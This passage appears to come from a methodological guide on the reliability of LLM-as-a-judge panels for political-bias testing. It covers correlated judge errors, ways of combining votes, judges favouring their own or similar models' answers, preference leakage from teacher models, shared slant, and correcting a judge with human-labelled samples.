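Mistakes in the human labels can also make the judges' errors look more correlated than they are. If the reference answer for an item is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong. This is a small problem with 100 labels per item, but political tests with two or three annotators would probably overstate how much their judges' errors overlap.

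Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found a similar pattern in political science. They had 13 models, three doctoral students and a group of crowd workers follow the same instructions on one classification task from each of 14 published studies. The models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that the students also disagreed about. Clarifying a vague set of instructions increased agreement among people and between people and models. A tester should therefore check the rubric for gaps before concluding that a panel's judges are too alike, since clarifying instructions is easier than finding better judges.

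### Why a different company isn't enough

In Kohli's data, sharing a developer made little difference. The two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.44, as did the two Meta models, while pairs from different companies averaged 0.39. The three highest correlations were all between models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. The lowest, 0.16, was between Gemini and one of the Llama models. Keeping only the most accurate model from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 votes, less than the original nine judges were worth. Two same-company pairs are too few to show that the developer doesn't matter, but the results do show that choosing judges from different developers doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will differ.

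In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers that 71 models gave to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and that 349 models gave to about 12,000. When two models in the smaller group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In the larger group, models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

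Models from the same company, or built on the same base model, chose the same wrong answers more often. Pairs of accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. On the 71-model dataset, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement, while sharing a company was associated with only 2.2 points more. A tester who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get three judges that make similar mistakes.

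The study doesn't establish why accurate models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite other research suggesting that different models come to represent information in similar ways. Part of the reason may simply be that weak models get easy questions wrong more or less at random, while strong models mostly fail on questions with a plausible wrong answer, which other strong models also tend to choose. Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect, because models that answered correctly would all be marked wrong for the same answer.

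Judges may also share mistakes for reasons other than similar training. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge, and found that both made many of the same errors. The paper lists possible causes, including overly literal reading, conventions missing from the rubric, similar training and a reluctance to give top marks, but its data can't separate their effects. The cause matters because a tester can add a missing convention to the rubric but can't retrain the judges.

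Using judges from different companies seems to help a little. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges, made from seven models with three prompts each. The judges checked facts about products for Amazon, such as whether a description supports the claim that an item is silver. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. All 21 judges together were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

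Li and colleagues found that choosing judges for their differences helps more than adding judges. They started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and replaced up to two of them. The best replacements usually ranked 15th to 32nd for accuracy and took the place of models in the top six. These swaps raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and a measure of its diversity by 25% to 56%. The researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items. They also needed human labels to find the right swaps.

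### Can a better way of combining votes help?

If the judges can't be made more independent, a better way of combining their votes might still make the verdicts more accurate. The best-known alternative to majority voting is the Dawid-Skene method of 1979. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority verdicts, and uses them to estimate how often each judge confuses one label with another. It then uses those error rates to work out the most probable answers, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

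The method assumes that, for any given right answer, the judges' errors are independent. If five judges share a mistake, their agreement makes them look reliable, and the method gives them more weight. In Kohli's test, the method lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. That rise closed about a tenth of the gap to the accuracy predicted for judges with independent errors, and no other reliable method did better. Weighting judges by their known accuracy, which requires knowing the right answers, gained 0.2 points at most. A rule that used the correlations between judges gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

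Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can get a third independent view from about two votes' worth of information. The formula doesn't establish this, because it covers only panels in which every judge has equal weight. A tester who can identify what causes the shared mistakes may be able to remove them. For example, judges that all favour the first answer make correlated errors, and swapping the order of the answers removes much of that correlation without changing the panel.

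Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to find such causes from the scores alone. The version for numerical scores works like this:

1. Measure how the judges' scores rise and fall together across many answers.
2. Separate links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that affect many judges at once.
3. Take the strongest hidden factor to be quality, and treat the others as distractions, such as a liking for length.
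4. Score each answer by giving more weight to the judges that follow the quality factor most closely.

With 11 to 20 small models as judges, CARE had lower error than simpler methods on all six sets of numerical ratings. Its largest reported improvement, 26.8%, is over majority voting, which is poorly suited to numerical ratings. On the same data, a plain average did much better than majority voting, and CARE's error was only 9% lower than the average's. Across the six datasets, CARE's error was 3% to 25% lower than that of the best simpler method on each.

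A second version of CARE, for verdicts and preferences, beat majority voting on all six datasets of that kind, by 3 to 21 points. In one of them, Civil Comments, judges decide whether online comments are toxic. Majority voting was right on 69.1% of the comments, Dawid-Skene on 73.5%, and the two versions of CARE on 74.9% and 77.8%.

These gains are evidence that modelling shared errors can help. They don't directly contradict Kohli, who used stronger judges and different tasks and didn't test CARE. But step 3 is risky in a test of political bias, because Zhao and colleagues assume that quality causes the strongest variation the judges share. When nearly every pair is even-handed, the pairs differ little in even-handedness, so the strongest shared factor might instead be length or a preference for one side. In the second case, CARE would report the judges' slant as fairness. Zhao and colleagues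 suggest checking the factor against a small set of human ratings when the assumption is in doubt, and anyone testing for political bias should always do so. The BT-sigma method, which gives more weight to consistent judges, has the same weakness.

### The case for a panel anyway

Comparing a panel with its best member is a demanding test, because a tester needs trusted labels to know which member is best. The nine judges in Kohli's study averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel's 72.0% was 4.5 points better than a randomly picked judge would score on average. The best judge also changed with the task. Qwen3-32B scored highest on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on SNLI and RewardBench. The best judge had also varied by task in the 2024 study of three small judges.

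Even with labels, it can be hard to tell which judge is best. The top two judges on MNLI differed by 1.7 points, about what chance alone could produce with 1,000 items. A tester with 100 labelled pairs could easily choose the wrong one. Using a panel protects against that mistake, a benefit that effective votes don't measure.

Scarinci and colleagues report that none of their 21 judges beat the full panel, even though the judges' errors overlapped. But the way the researchers labelled the data helped the panel. Each product came with a label from the program that had generated it, and if the panel's majority agreed with that label, the researchers accepted it without asking a person. This happened for 89% of products, and the panel was automatically counted as right on those. In a later check of 400 such cases, the panel was wrong in 3%, so the advantage was probably modest. All 100 unanimous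 verdicts in that check were correct, compared with 90.9% on Kohli's items. Unanimous verdicts are evidently more reliable on simple factual questions, such as whether a laptop stand is silver, than on questions where people disagree.

If a tester has enough labels to show that one judge is clearly better at the task, using that judge alone is the better choice. Without enough labels, a small panel is a sensible precaution. There is little reason to use more than five judges, since in Kohli's data five gave 90% of the effective votes that nine did.

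### Do the figures apply to judging bias?

The main figures come from tasks involving inference, product facts and general preferences. No study described here has measured how correlated judges' errors are on pairs of mirrored political prompts. Amayuelas and colleagues had three judges grade 2,419 such pairs, but they had no human verdicts for comparison, so they could measure only how much the judges agreed.

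In *Polistemics* (2026), a test of how models convey information about politics and elections, three judges were unanimous on 93% of impartiality verdicts. About 96.6% of those verdicts were passes. Three judges passing answers at random at that rate would be unanimous 90% of the time, so the 93% rate is almost no evidence about whether their mistakes overlap.

The closest direct measurement is of toxicity judgments. Li and colleagues had a different panel of 32 models label 1,000 comments from the Civil Comments data, each of which at least 50 people had already rated. The panel provided as much information as 1.68 independent votes, which implies an error correlation of about 0.58, higher than for inference. The sample included many borderline comments, on which a single difference between the models' standard and people's could produce much of the correlation. For example, if most people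 call a comment toxic when it insults someone but the models require a slur, all 32 models would miss the same insults. Models judging political bias could also share a strict or lenient standard.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) allows a rough estimate for political text. Three AI judges and three people rated the stance of the same 200 answers. On average, the AI judges' ratings correlated with one another at 0.79, and the people's at 0.77. The median AI rating correlated with the human consensus at 0.85. If the AI judges differed from people only through independent errors, this correlation should have been about 0.91.

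The shortfall can be used to estimate how much the judges' errors overlap. The published figures imply that each AI judge would have a correlation of about 0.83 with the average of a very large number of human raters. If two judges had nothing in common beyond their agreement with that average, their correlation with each other would be 0.83 × 0.83, or about 0.68, but it was actually 0.79. The human average leaves about 0.32 of each judge's variation unexplained, and the extra 0.11 is about a third of that, which gives an error correlation of roughly 0.34. This is close to Kohli's figures and would make three judges worth about 1.8 independent votes.

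With only 200 answers, the data fit any value from about 0.15 to 0.45. The estimate also assumes that the three people erred independently, and it can't detect a lean that affects every answer equally. Such a lean may well exist, since the judges from three companies in Khetan and Khetan's study all placed the balanced control answer left of centre, with very similar scores.

Other evidence suggests that judges' errors on sensitive topics can differ. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the open-weight model Zephyr tended to miss hate speech in tweets, while Mistral wrongly flagged 60.4% of the harmless tweets and Qwen 53.3%. A majority vote doesn't necessarily correct such opposite errors. Even if Mistral and Qwen erred independently, both would flag about 32% of harmless tweets, and the majority would be wrong on those whatever Zephyr answered. Voting helped in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026),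 which tested models on harmful posts about US elections. A vote of three models generally agreed better with crowd workers than single models did, especially when the models came from different families. Votes of five did slightly worse.

Whether nine judges of political bias would be worth two independent votes depends on why they make mistakes. If they miss uneven pairs for a shared reason, such as counting any long answer as help, two could be about right or even too high. If their mistakes come from political leanings that differ between developers, two could be too low. Measuring how far their errors correlate also requires a right answer. Where people on the two political sides disagree about whether a pair is even-handed, the correlation would depend on which side's verdicts are treated as correct.

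A tester can measure the correlation, but will need more labels than Kohli's results suggest. Kohli's estimate became stable with 200 to 300 items, on a task where the judges were wrong about a third of the time. A judge that errs on 5% of mirrored pairs makes only 10 to 15 mistakes in a sample that size, too few to estimate what share of them another judge also makes. Adding deliberately uneven pairs would give the judges more chances to err. The tester should calculate the correlation separately for uneven and fair pairs, because judges may miss the same uneven pairs but wrongly flag different fair ones.

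## What happens when judges share the bias of the models they grade

Judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. This is especially damaging in a bias test when the judges share the graded model's bias, because they rate its slanted answers as fair and their agreement seems to confirm that the model is neutral.

An AI judge can grade a model too leniently for three reasons. It may favour its own outputs, it may favour outputs from models similar to it, or, even without favouring any model, it may share the graded model's slant and so rate slanted outputs as neutral. Using a judge from another company removes self-preference and probably reduces favouritism towards similar models, but it does not correct for a slant that all the companies' models share.

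### Judges that prefer their own answers

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, ran the best-known early test of whether models favour their own writing. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, and each then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time. If GPT-3.5 applies the same standard, it should prefer its own 30% of the time, so the two rates should add up to 100%. The rates added up to more than 100% for every pair of models, so the judges' standards differed in a way that favoured their own work.

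GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those written by humans and other models with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose as recognition improved. When the researchers swapped the labels naming each summary's author, the GPT models preferred whichever summary carried their own name on one dataset, but the swap made no clear difference on the other. This is some evidence that recognition causes the preference, though a model could also prefer its own summaries without recognising them if it writes in the style it rates highly.

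A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. To separate favouritism from quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the verdicts of three outside models as the measure of quality. This works only if the outside models don't share the judge's biases, because the method would count any shared bias as quality.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones in both orders, and the researchers recorded how often it chose its own both times. From this they subtracted a baseline, which is how often the model chose a designated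 answer both times when it had written neither. These are five of the results:

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little preference either way. Even among the thirteen models that picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the quality clearly differed, six noticeably favoured themselves, four noticeably favoured others and three were roughly neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge in Anthropic's 2025 test, was the hardest of all the models on its own answers.

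The study is better at showing that judges differ than at explaining why. Yang and colleagues' baseline is meant to remove general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, but can't. It counts every pair twice, with each answer in turn as the designated one, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same when the order of the answers changes, whatever the judge's tastes are. A judge that prefers long answers and writes long ones will still appear to favour itself. The "equal" answers may not be equal either, since GPT-5 and Gemini scored the same answer 0.54 points apart on average, about twice the difference allowed between the two answers in a pair.

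The researchers reduced self-preference in four models by an average of 31.5%. They had each model choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. LongCat's self-preference fell by 69.9%, so the other three models improved much less on average. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first didn't reliably help.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, have a better control. Suppose a judge got a question wrong, another model got it right, and the judge prefers its own answer. That looks like favouritism, but a judge that can't solve the question may be unable to recognise a wrong answer from anyone. So the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and asked again:

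self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer).

In both cases the alternative is the same correct answer. For open-ended questions, the researchers replaced the wrong answer with one that outside judges rated worse.

They repeated four earlier studies with this control. It accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. Five sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, gave these results on open-ended questions:

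| Size (billions of parameters) | Picked its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The larger judges picked their own answers less often when those answers were worse, but a larger share of the mistakes they still made came from favouritism. The smallest judge chose almost at random. These results cover only one old series of models, but they are a reason not to assume that stronger judges are free of self-preference.

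Mirrored prompts limit the effect of a judge favoring its own work, because the same model writes both essays and the judge doesn't compare them with another model's. A judge that is lenient toward its own essays could still pass too many uneven pairs, which may partly explain why Command-A scored itself 12.9 points higher than the other judges did on average.

### Judges that prefer models like themselves

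Leaving a judge's own answers out of the test doesn't help if the judge also favours models similar to itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) looked for this bias using a similarity measure called CAPA, which works like Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracies.

If two models were each right on 80% of four-option questions, independently of each other, both would be right on 64% and both would be wrong on 4%. They would pick the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both were wrong, or 1.3% of all questions. Chance agreement is therefore 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 75% of questions, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. The full version uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its final choice. CAPA also counts two different wrong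 answers as a disagreement, which a simple comparison of which questions the models got wrong does not.

Nine AI judges marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, and these results were used to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The correlation between similarity and the judge's score averaged 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. In the multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

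Much of the 0.84 correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and its score comes from accuracy, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. It was statistically significant for all nine judges and generally weaker for the larger ones.

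This can happen without favouritism in the ordinary sense, because a judge with no answer key has to rely on its own answer. If its answer is wrongly 12, it will mark 12 as correct whichever model gave it, and the models that answer 12 will tend to be the ones that resemble the judge. The same could happen when a judge and a graded model share an error about what counts as a neutral description of abortion. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so newer judges may be more exposed to this problem.

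A judge can also resemble a model because it helped to train that model. Developers often train one model (the "student") on text written by another (the "teacher"). In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether teachers favour their own students when judging. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, with the teachers of both students as judges.

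The preference leakage score measures how much more often student models win when their own teacher judges them than when the other teacher does. If each teacher gives its own student 64% of the wins, the score is (64 − 36) / (64 + 36), or 28%. The experiments used two base models as the students.

| Teachers and judges | Score with Mistral-7B students | Score with Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
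| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that neither can favour its own student over the other's, or Gemini may be the only one with a strong preference. The score can't distinguish these explanations, because it combines both judges' verdicts and one biased judge is enough to raise it.

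Li and colleagues found more leakage when a larger share of the training text came from the judge, and the smallest students benefited most. The effect was also worse on subjective questions, which is a concern for political tests. They also consider it a risk when one model descends from the other or both belong to the same family. Outsiders often can't check for this because most developers don't disclose their training data.

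Garg (November 2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found much less favouritism when models with different trained characters scored the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. They were also no better at recognising the character of a story's author when the author came from their own model family. Stories aren't political answers, but the result suggests that character training may do more to change a judge's scores for all models than to make it favour models like itself.

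### A slant that looks neutral

A judge can be impartial between the models it grades and still get a bias test wrong. Suppose a scale runs from −1 (fully right-wing) to +1 (fully left-wing), with 0 as neutral. Model A's answers lean +0.4 and Model B's lean +0.1. Every available judge treats +0.3 as neutral, so it scores every answer 0.3 too low.

| | True lean | One judge's reading | Average of five judges |
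|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Model B | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Gap between them | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Because the five judges share the same bias, their combined result is as wrong as one judge's. A larger panel would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number.

The table still shows the correct gap between the models and correctly places A to the left of B. But most testers want to know which model is more neutral, and the table gets this wrong. Model A appears to be 0.1 from neutral and Model B 0.2, although B is really much closer. A constant error shifts both scores equally, so it cancels when a tester compares them with each other, but not when the tester measures each model's distance from neutral.

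In a mirrored-prompt test, a slanted judge can make a slanted model look fair, but it can also make the model look more slanted than it is. Suppose a model writes a fluent essay against gun control that leaves out the argument that opponents of gun control think matters most. A judge with the same gap in its knowledge won't notice the omission and will rate the pair of essays as balanced. However, a judge that finds arguments for gun control more persuasive would exaggerate an imbalance in favor of gun control, and could hide an imbalance against it.

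It isn't known whether current judges share a slant of this kind. In surveys, Americans saw nearly all the models they rated as left-leaning, so models used as judges may also put the centre too far left. Judges with that bias should rate a balanced answer as right-wing, but the three PoliticsBench judges placed the balanced control answer left of centre. This is the most direct evidence available, and it is evidence against the error in the example, though one answer can't settle the question.

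### Does judge bias cancel when models are compared?

If a judge makes the same error on every model, its scores will be off but the differences between models can still be trusted. Testers often assume they can trust these differences, and the nearly identical rankings from Abboud and colleagues' two judges fit this assumption. However, several ordinary things can make a judge's error differ from one model to another.

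Suppose Model A's true average lean is 0.4 and Model B's is 0.1, and the judge scores answers on abortion 0.5 too low and answers on taxes 0.1 too low. If each model answers equal numbers of questions on both topics, both averages are 0.3 too low and the measured gap between them is still 0.3. Now suppose B refuses most of the abortion questions, so that only 10% of its scored answers are on abortion. Its average error is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14, so its measured average is −0.04 instead of −0.2. The measured gap falls to 0.14, although neither model's lean has changed.

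Comparing topics is even riskier. A judge that shares a model's lean of +0.5 on abortion and +0.1 on taxes would rate the model neutral on both.

A judge's error can depend on how similar the judge is to the model it grades. Suppose the true bias scores are 0.4 for Model A and 0.1 for Model B. If the judge uses the same loaded phrases as A, it might score A 0.4 too low and B only 0.1 too low. Both models would then score 0, which hides the gap between them. A panel of judges that all resemble A in this way would agree on these wrong scores.

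Verdicts that are simply pass or fail have a further problem, which arises even when the judge treats every model alike. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the direction of the error depends on the model's true rate. Suppose a judge passes 96% of even-handed pairs and catches 60% of uneven ones. These are the scores it would give to two models:

- a model that is 95% even-handed: 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 93.2%
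- a model that is 85% even-handed: 0.85 × 0.96 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 87.6%

One score is too low and the other too high, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 5.6. The ranking is still correct, and correcting for the judge's error rates, as Jain and colleagues did, would recover the true gap.

If the judge's error rates differ between models, it can even rank them in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction that suits one model may not suit another. Suppose the judge correctly passes 96% of the even-handed pairs from each of two models. It catches 60% of the uneven pairs from the first model, which is 95% even-handed, but only 30% of those from the second, which is 90% even-handed and shares the judge's bias. The second model then scores 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 93.4%, slightly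 ahead of the better model's 93.2%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can reverse a ranking completely. For example, a judge might answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and Model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. The judge marks both models against its own answers. It agrees with A on the 80 they both got right and the 15 they both got wrong, so A scores 95. It agrees with B on the same 80 and the 5 they both got wrong, so B scores 85. The true scores are 85 for A and 95 for B, but the judge ranks A first because A shares more of its mistakes.

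Dorner and colleagues graded ten leading models against answers from Llama 3 70B, which was itself 79% accurate, and the resulting ranking was badly out of order. This can happen even when a judge usually agrees with people. In the worst case, a judge that agrees with people on 92% of items can score one model 8 percentage points too high and another 8 points too low, so the order of two models is certain only if the judge's scores for them differ by more than 16 points.

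### Excluding related judges

The simplest remedy is to keep a judge from grading models from its own family, as Abboud and colleagues did. This takes almost no extra work and removes the most obvious conflict of interest. A judge may still resemble another company's model if that model was trained on text the judge generated.

A tester can measure how similar the judge is to the graded models instead of relying on company names. The tester gives them all the same multiple-choice questions, calculates a CAPA value for each pair, and can then prefer judges that are about equally similar to all the graded models. This wouldn't remove a slant they all share, but it should make the error more even across the graded models. It is unclear whether similarity on exam questions predicts similarity on politics, so the questions should include political ones where possible.

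*EigenBench* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach, having models grade one another against a written set of values and giving more weight as judges to the models that score best. This assumes that a model whose behaviour fits the values better is also better at judging whether others' behaviour does. That may be true of some values, but Yang and colleagues found that the quality of a model's answers didn't predict its impartiality as a judge. If most of the models share a slant, they could give one another high scores, and the weighting would strengthen the slant.

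### Judges with opposing leanings

A tester can combine judges that err in opposite directions instead of looking for a neutral one. If one judge scores every answer 0.3 too low and another scores it 0.3 too high, the average of their scores is correct. If the second scores it only 0.1 too high, the average is still 0.1 too low.

Finding out which way each judge errs is difficult, and role-play was a poor guide to this in PoliticsBench. Garg's results suggest that training judges to have different characters would at least make their scores differ, but the tester would still have to measure the direction and size of the differences.

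Once a tester knows each judge's error, subtracting it is simpler than looking for another judge with the opposite error. Judges with opposite errors are then mainly useful for finding answers they disagree on, which people can then read.

### Planted answers of known slant

Answers with known scores can show how large a judge's error is, as well as expose a misread scale or rubric. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to measure the effect of surface features. As in the CALM tests, they added irrelevant cues to answers, such as a note that most reviewers liked the answer or that an extremist had written it. The answers covered 4,500 questions, and seven judges scored them with and without the cues. Negative cues generally changed the scores more than positive ones.

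In three smaller open models, the researchers also found patterns of internal activity that accompanied the biased scores. Adding such a pattern made a judge score a clean answer as if it contained the cue, and subtracting it returned the score of an answer with the cue to its original level. The patterns also helped predict which verdicts would go wrong on new question sets. When a predictor using them compared a bad verdict with a sound one, it ranked the bad verdict as riskier 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for a method that used only the text. This approach might eventually help detect political slant in judges, but it requires access to a model's internals, which companies like Anthropic and OpenAI don't give to outside testers of their commercial models.

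These cues test how a judge reacts to irrelevant information, not how it reads the content itself. For that, the planted answers need a known political lean, which has to come from people on both sides. Suppose people place three planted answers at −0.4, 0 and +0.4. Two judges might read them like this:

| Planted answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
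| +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Judge 1 reads everything 0.3 too low, so the tester can add 0.3 to its scores. Judge 2 also puts the centre 0.3 too low, but it sees only half of the real differences between answers. Its readings follow the formula

reading = 0.5 × true lean − 0.3,

so an answer that it reads as −0.1 really leans +0.4. With only the balanced answer, the tester would have treated the two judges as equivalent. In practice the readings would be noisier, and the tester would want dozens of planted answers on each topic rather than three.

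Planted answers also have to resemble the answers in the real test. A judge may spot an obvious campaign speech and still miss a subtle omission in a polished reply. Human-written answers won't reveal an error that depends on how similar the judge is to the graded model. To check for that error, the tester can take real answers from each model, remove the best argument for one side and see whether the judge's score moves by the same amount for every model. This shows whether the judge is less sensitive to slant in some models' answers, but it doesn't establish where the centre is.

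### How much reading a judge can save

The most direct remedy is to have people read a random sample of the answers and use it to correct the judge. Dorner and colleagues analyse a standard method for this:

corrected score = judge's score on all answers + (people's score − judge's score) on the sample.

Suppose a judge passes 95% of 10,000 mirrored pairs. People also read 500 of those pairs and pass 90% of them, while the judge passes 95% of the same 500. The corrected score is 95% + (90% − 95%) = 90%. On average, this correction removes a bias that the judge shares with the model, as long as the people don't share it too. The tester doesn't need to know what caused the error.

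Unfortunately, it saves less human work than testers might hope. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is right no more often than the graded model succeeds, its verdicts can at most double the value of the human labels. With 500 human labels and an unlimited number of AI verdicts, the estimate can be no more precise than one from 1,000 human labels alone. The general limit is

gain ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²),

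where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Under the condition in the proof, ρ² can't be more than one half, which makes the gain at most 2.

Even-handedness tests can easily meet that condition. If a model is even-handed on 95% of pairs and the judge is right on 92%, the judge is wrong more often than the model is uneven, so its verdicts are weak evidence of which pairs are uneven. The actual gain can be far below the limit. A judge that passes 94% of even-handed pairs and catches 54% of uneven ones is right 92% of the time, but adding its verdicts to 500 human labels would be only as useful as having about 580 human labels.

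The problem gets worse as models improve. For a model that is 99% even-handed, a judge has to be right more than 99% of the time before the limit rises above 2. For a tenfold saving, the judge could make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model, or 2 in every 1,000 pairs.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the possible gain was usually below a factor of 2, often well below. It exceeded 2 when leading models graded much weaker ones, and barely did so when a judge reported probabilities and graded a model only 5% less accurate than itself. The proof assumes that people read a random sample of answers. Reading more of the answers the judge is likely to get wrong can help somewhat, but when the researchers tested one such method, the judge still rarely more than doubled the value of the labels. The limit matters less when judging is much easier than the task itself. For example, spotting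 a refusal is easy, so a judge may save far more human work there than when comparing two essays.

Testers could reduce human labeling further by assuming that a judge makes the same errors on a new model as on older ones, and reusing the old correction. This is risky because the new model may resemble the judge more than the old ones did. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a partial solution by including the judge's error rates in the estimate and letting them differ between groups of outputs. For example, a tester could group answers by topic so that a judge's errors on abortion don't distort the correction for taxes. Each group would then need its own human labels.

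The choice of readers matters as much as their number. If all the readers who label the sample share the AI judges' slant, they will agree with the judges, so the correction will be close to zero and the error will remain. The sample therefore needs readers from both sides of each issue, and the tester should report each side's verdicts separately before combining them.
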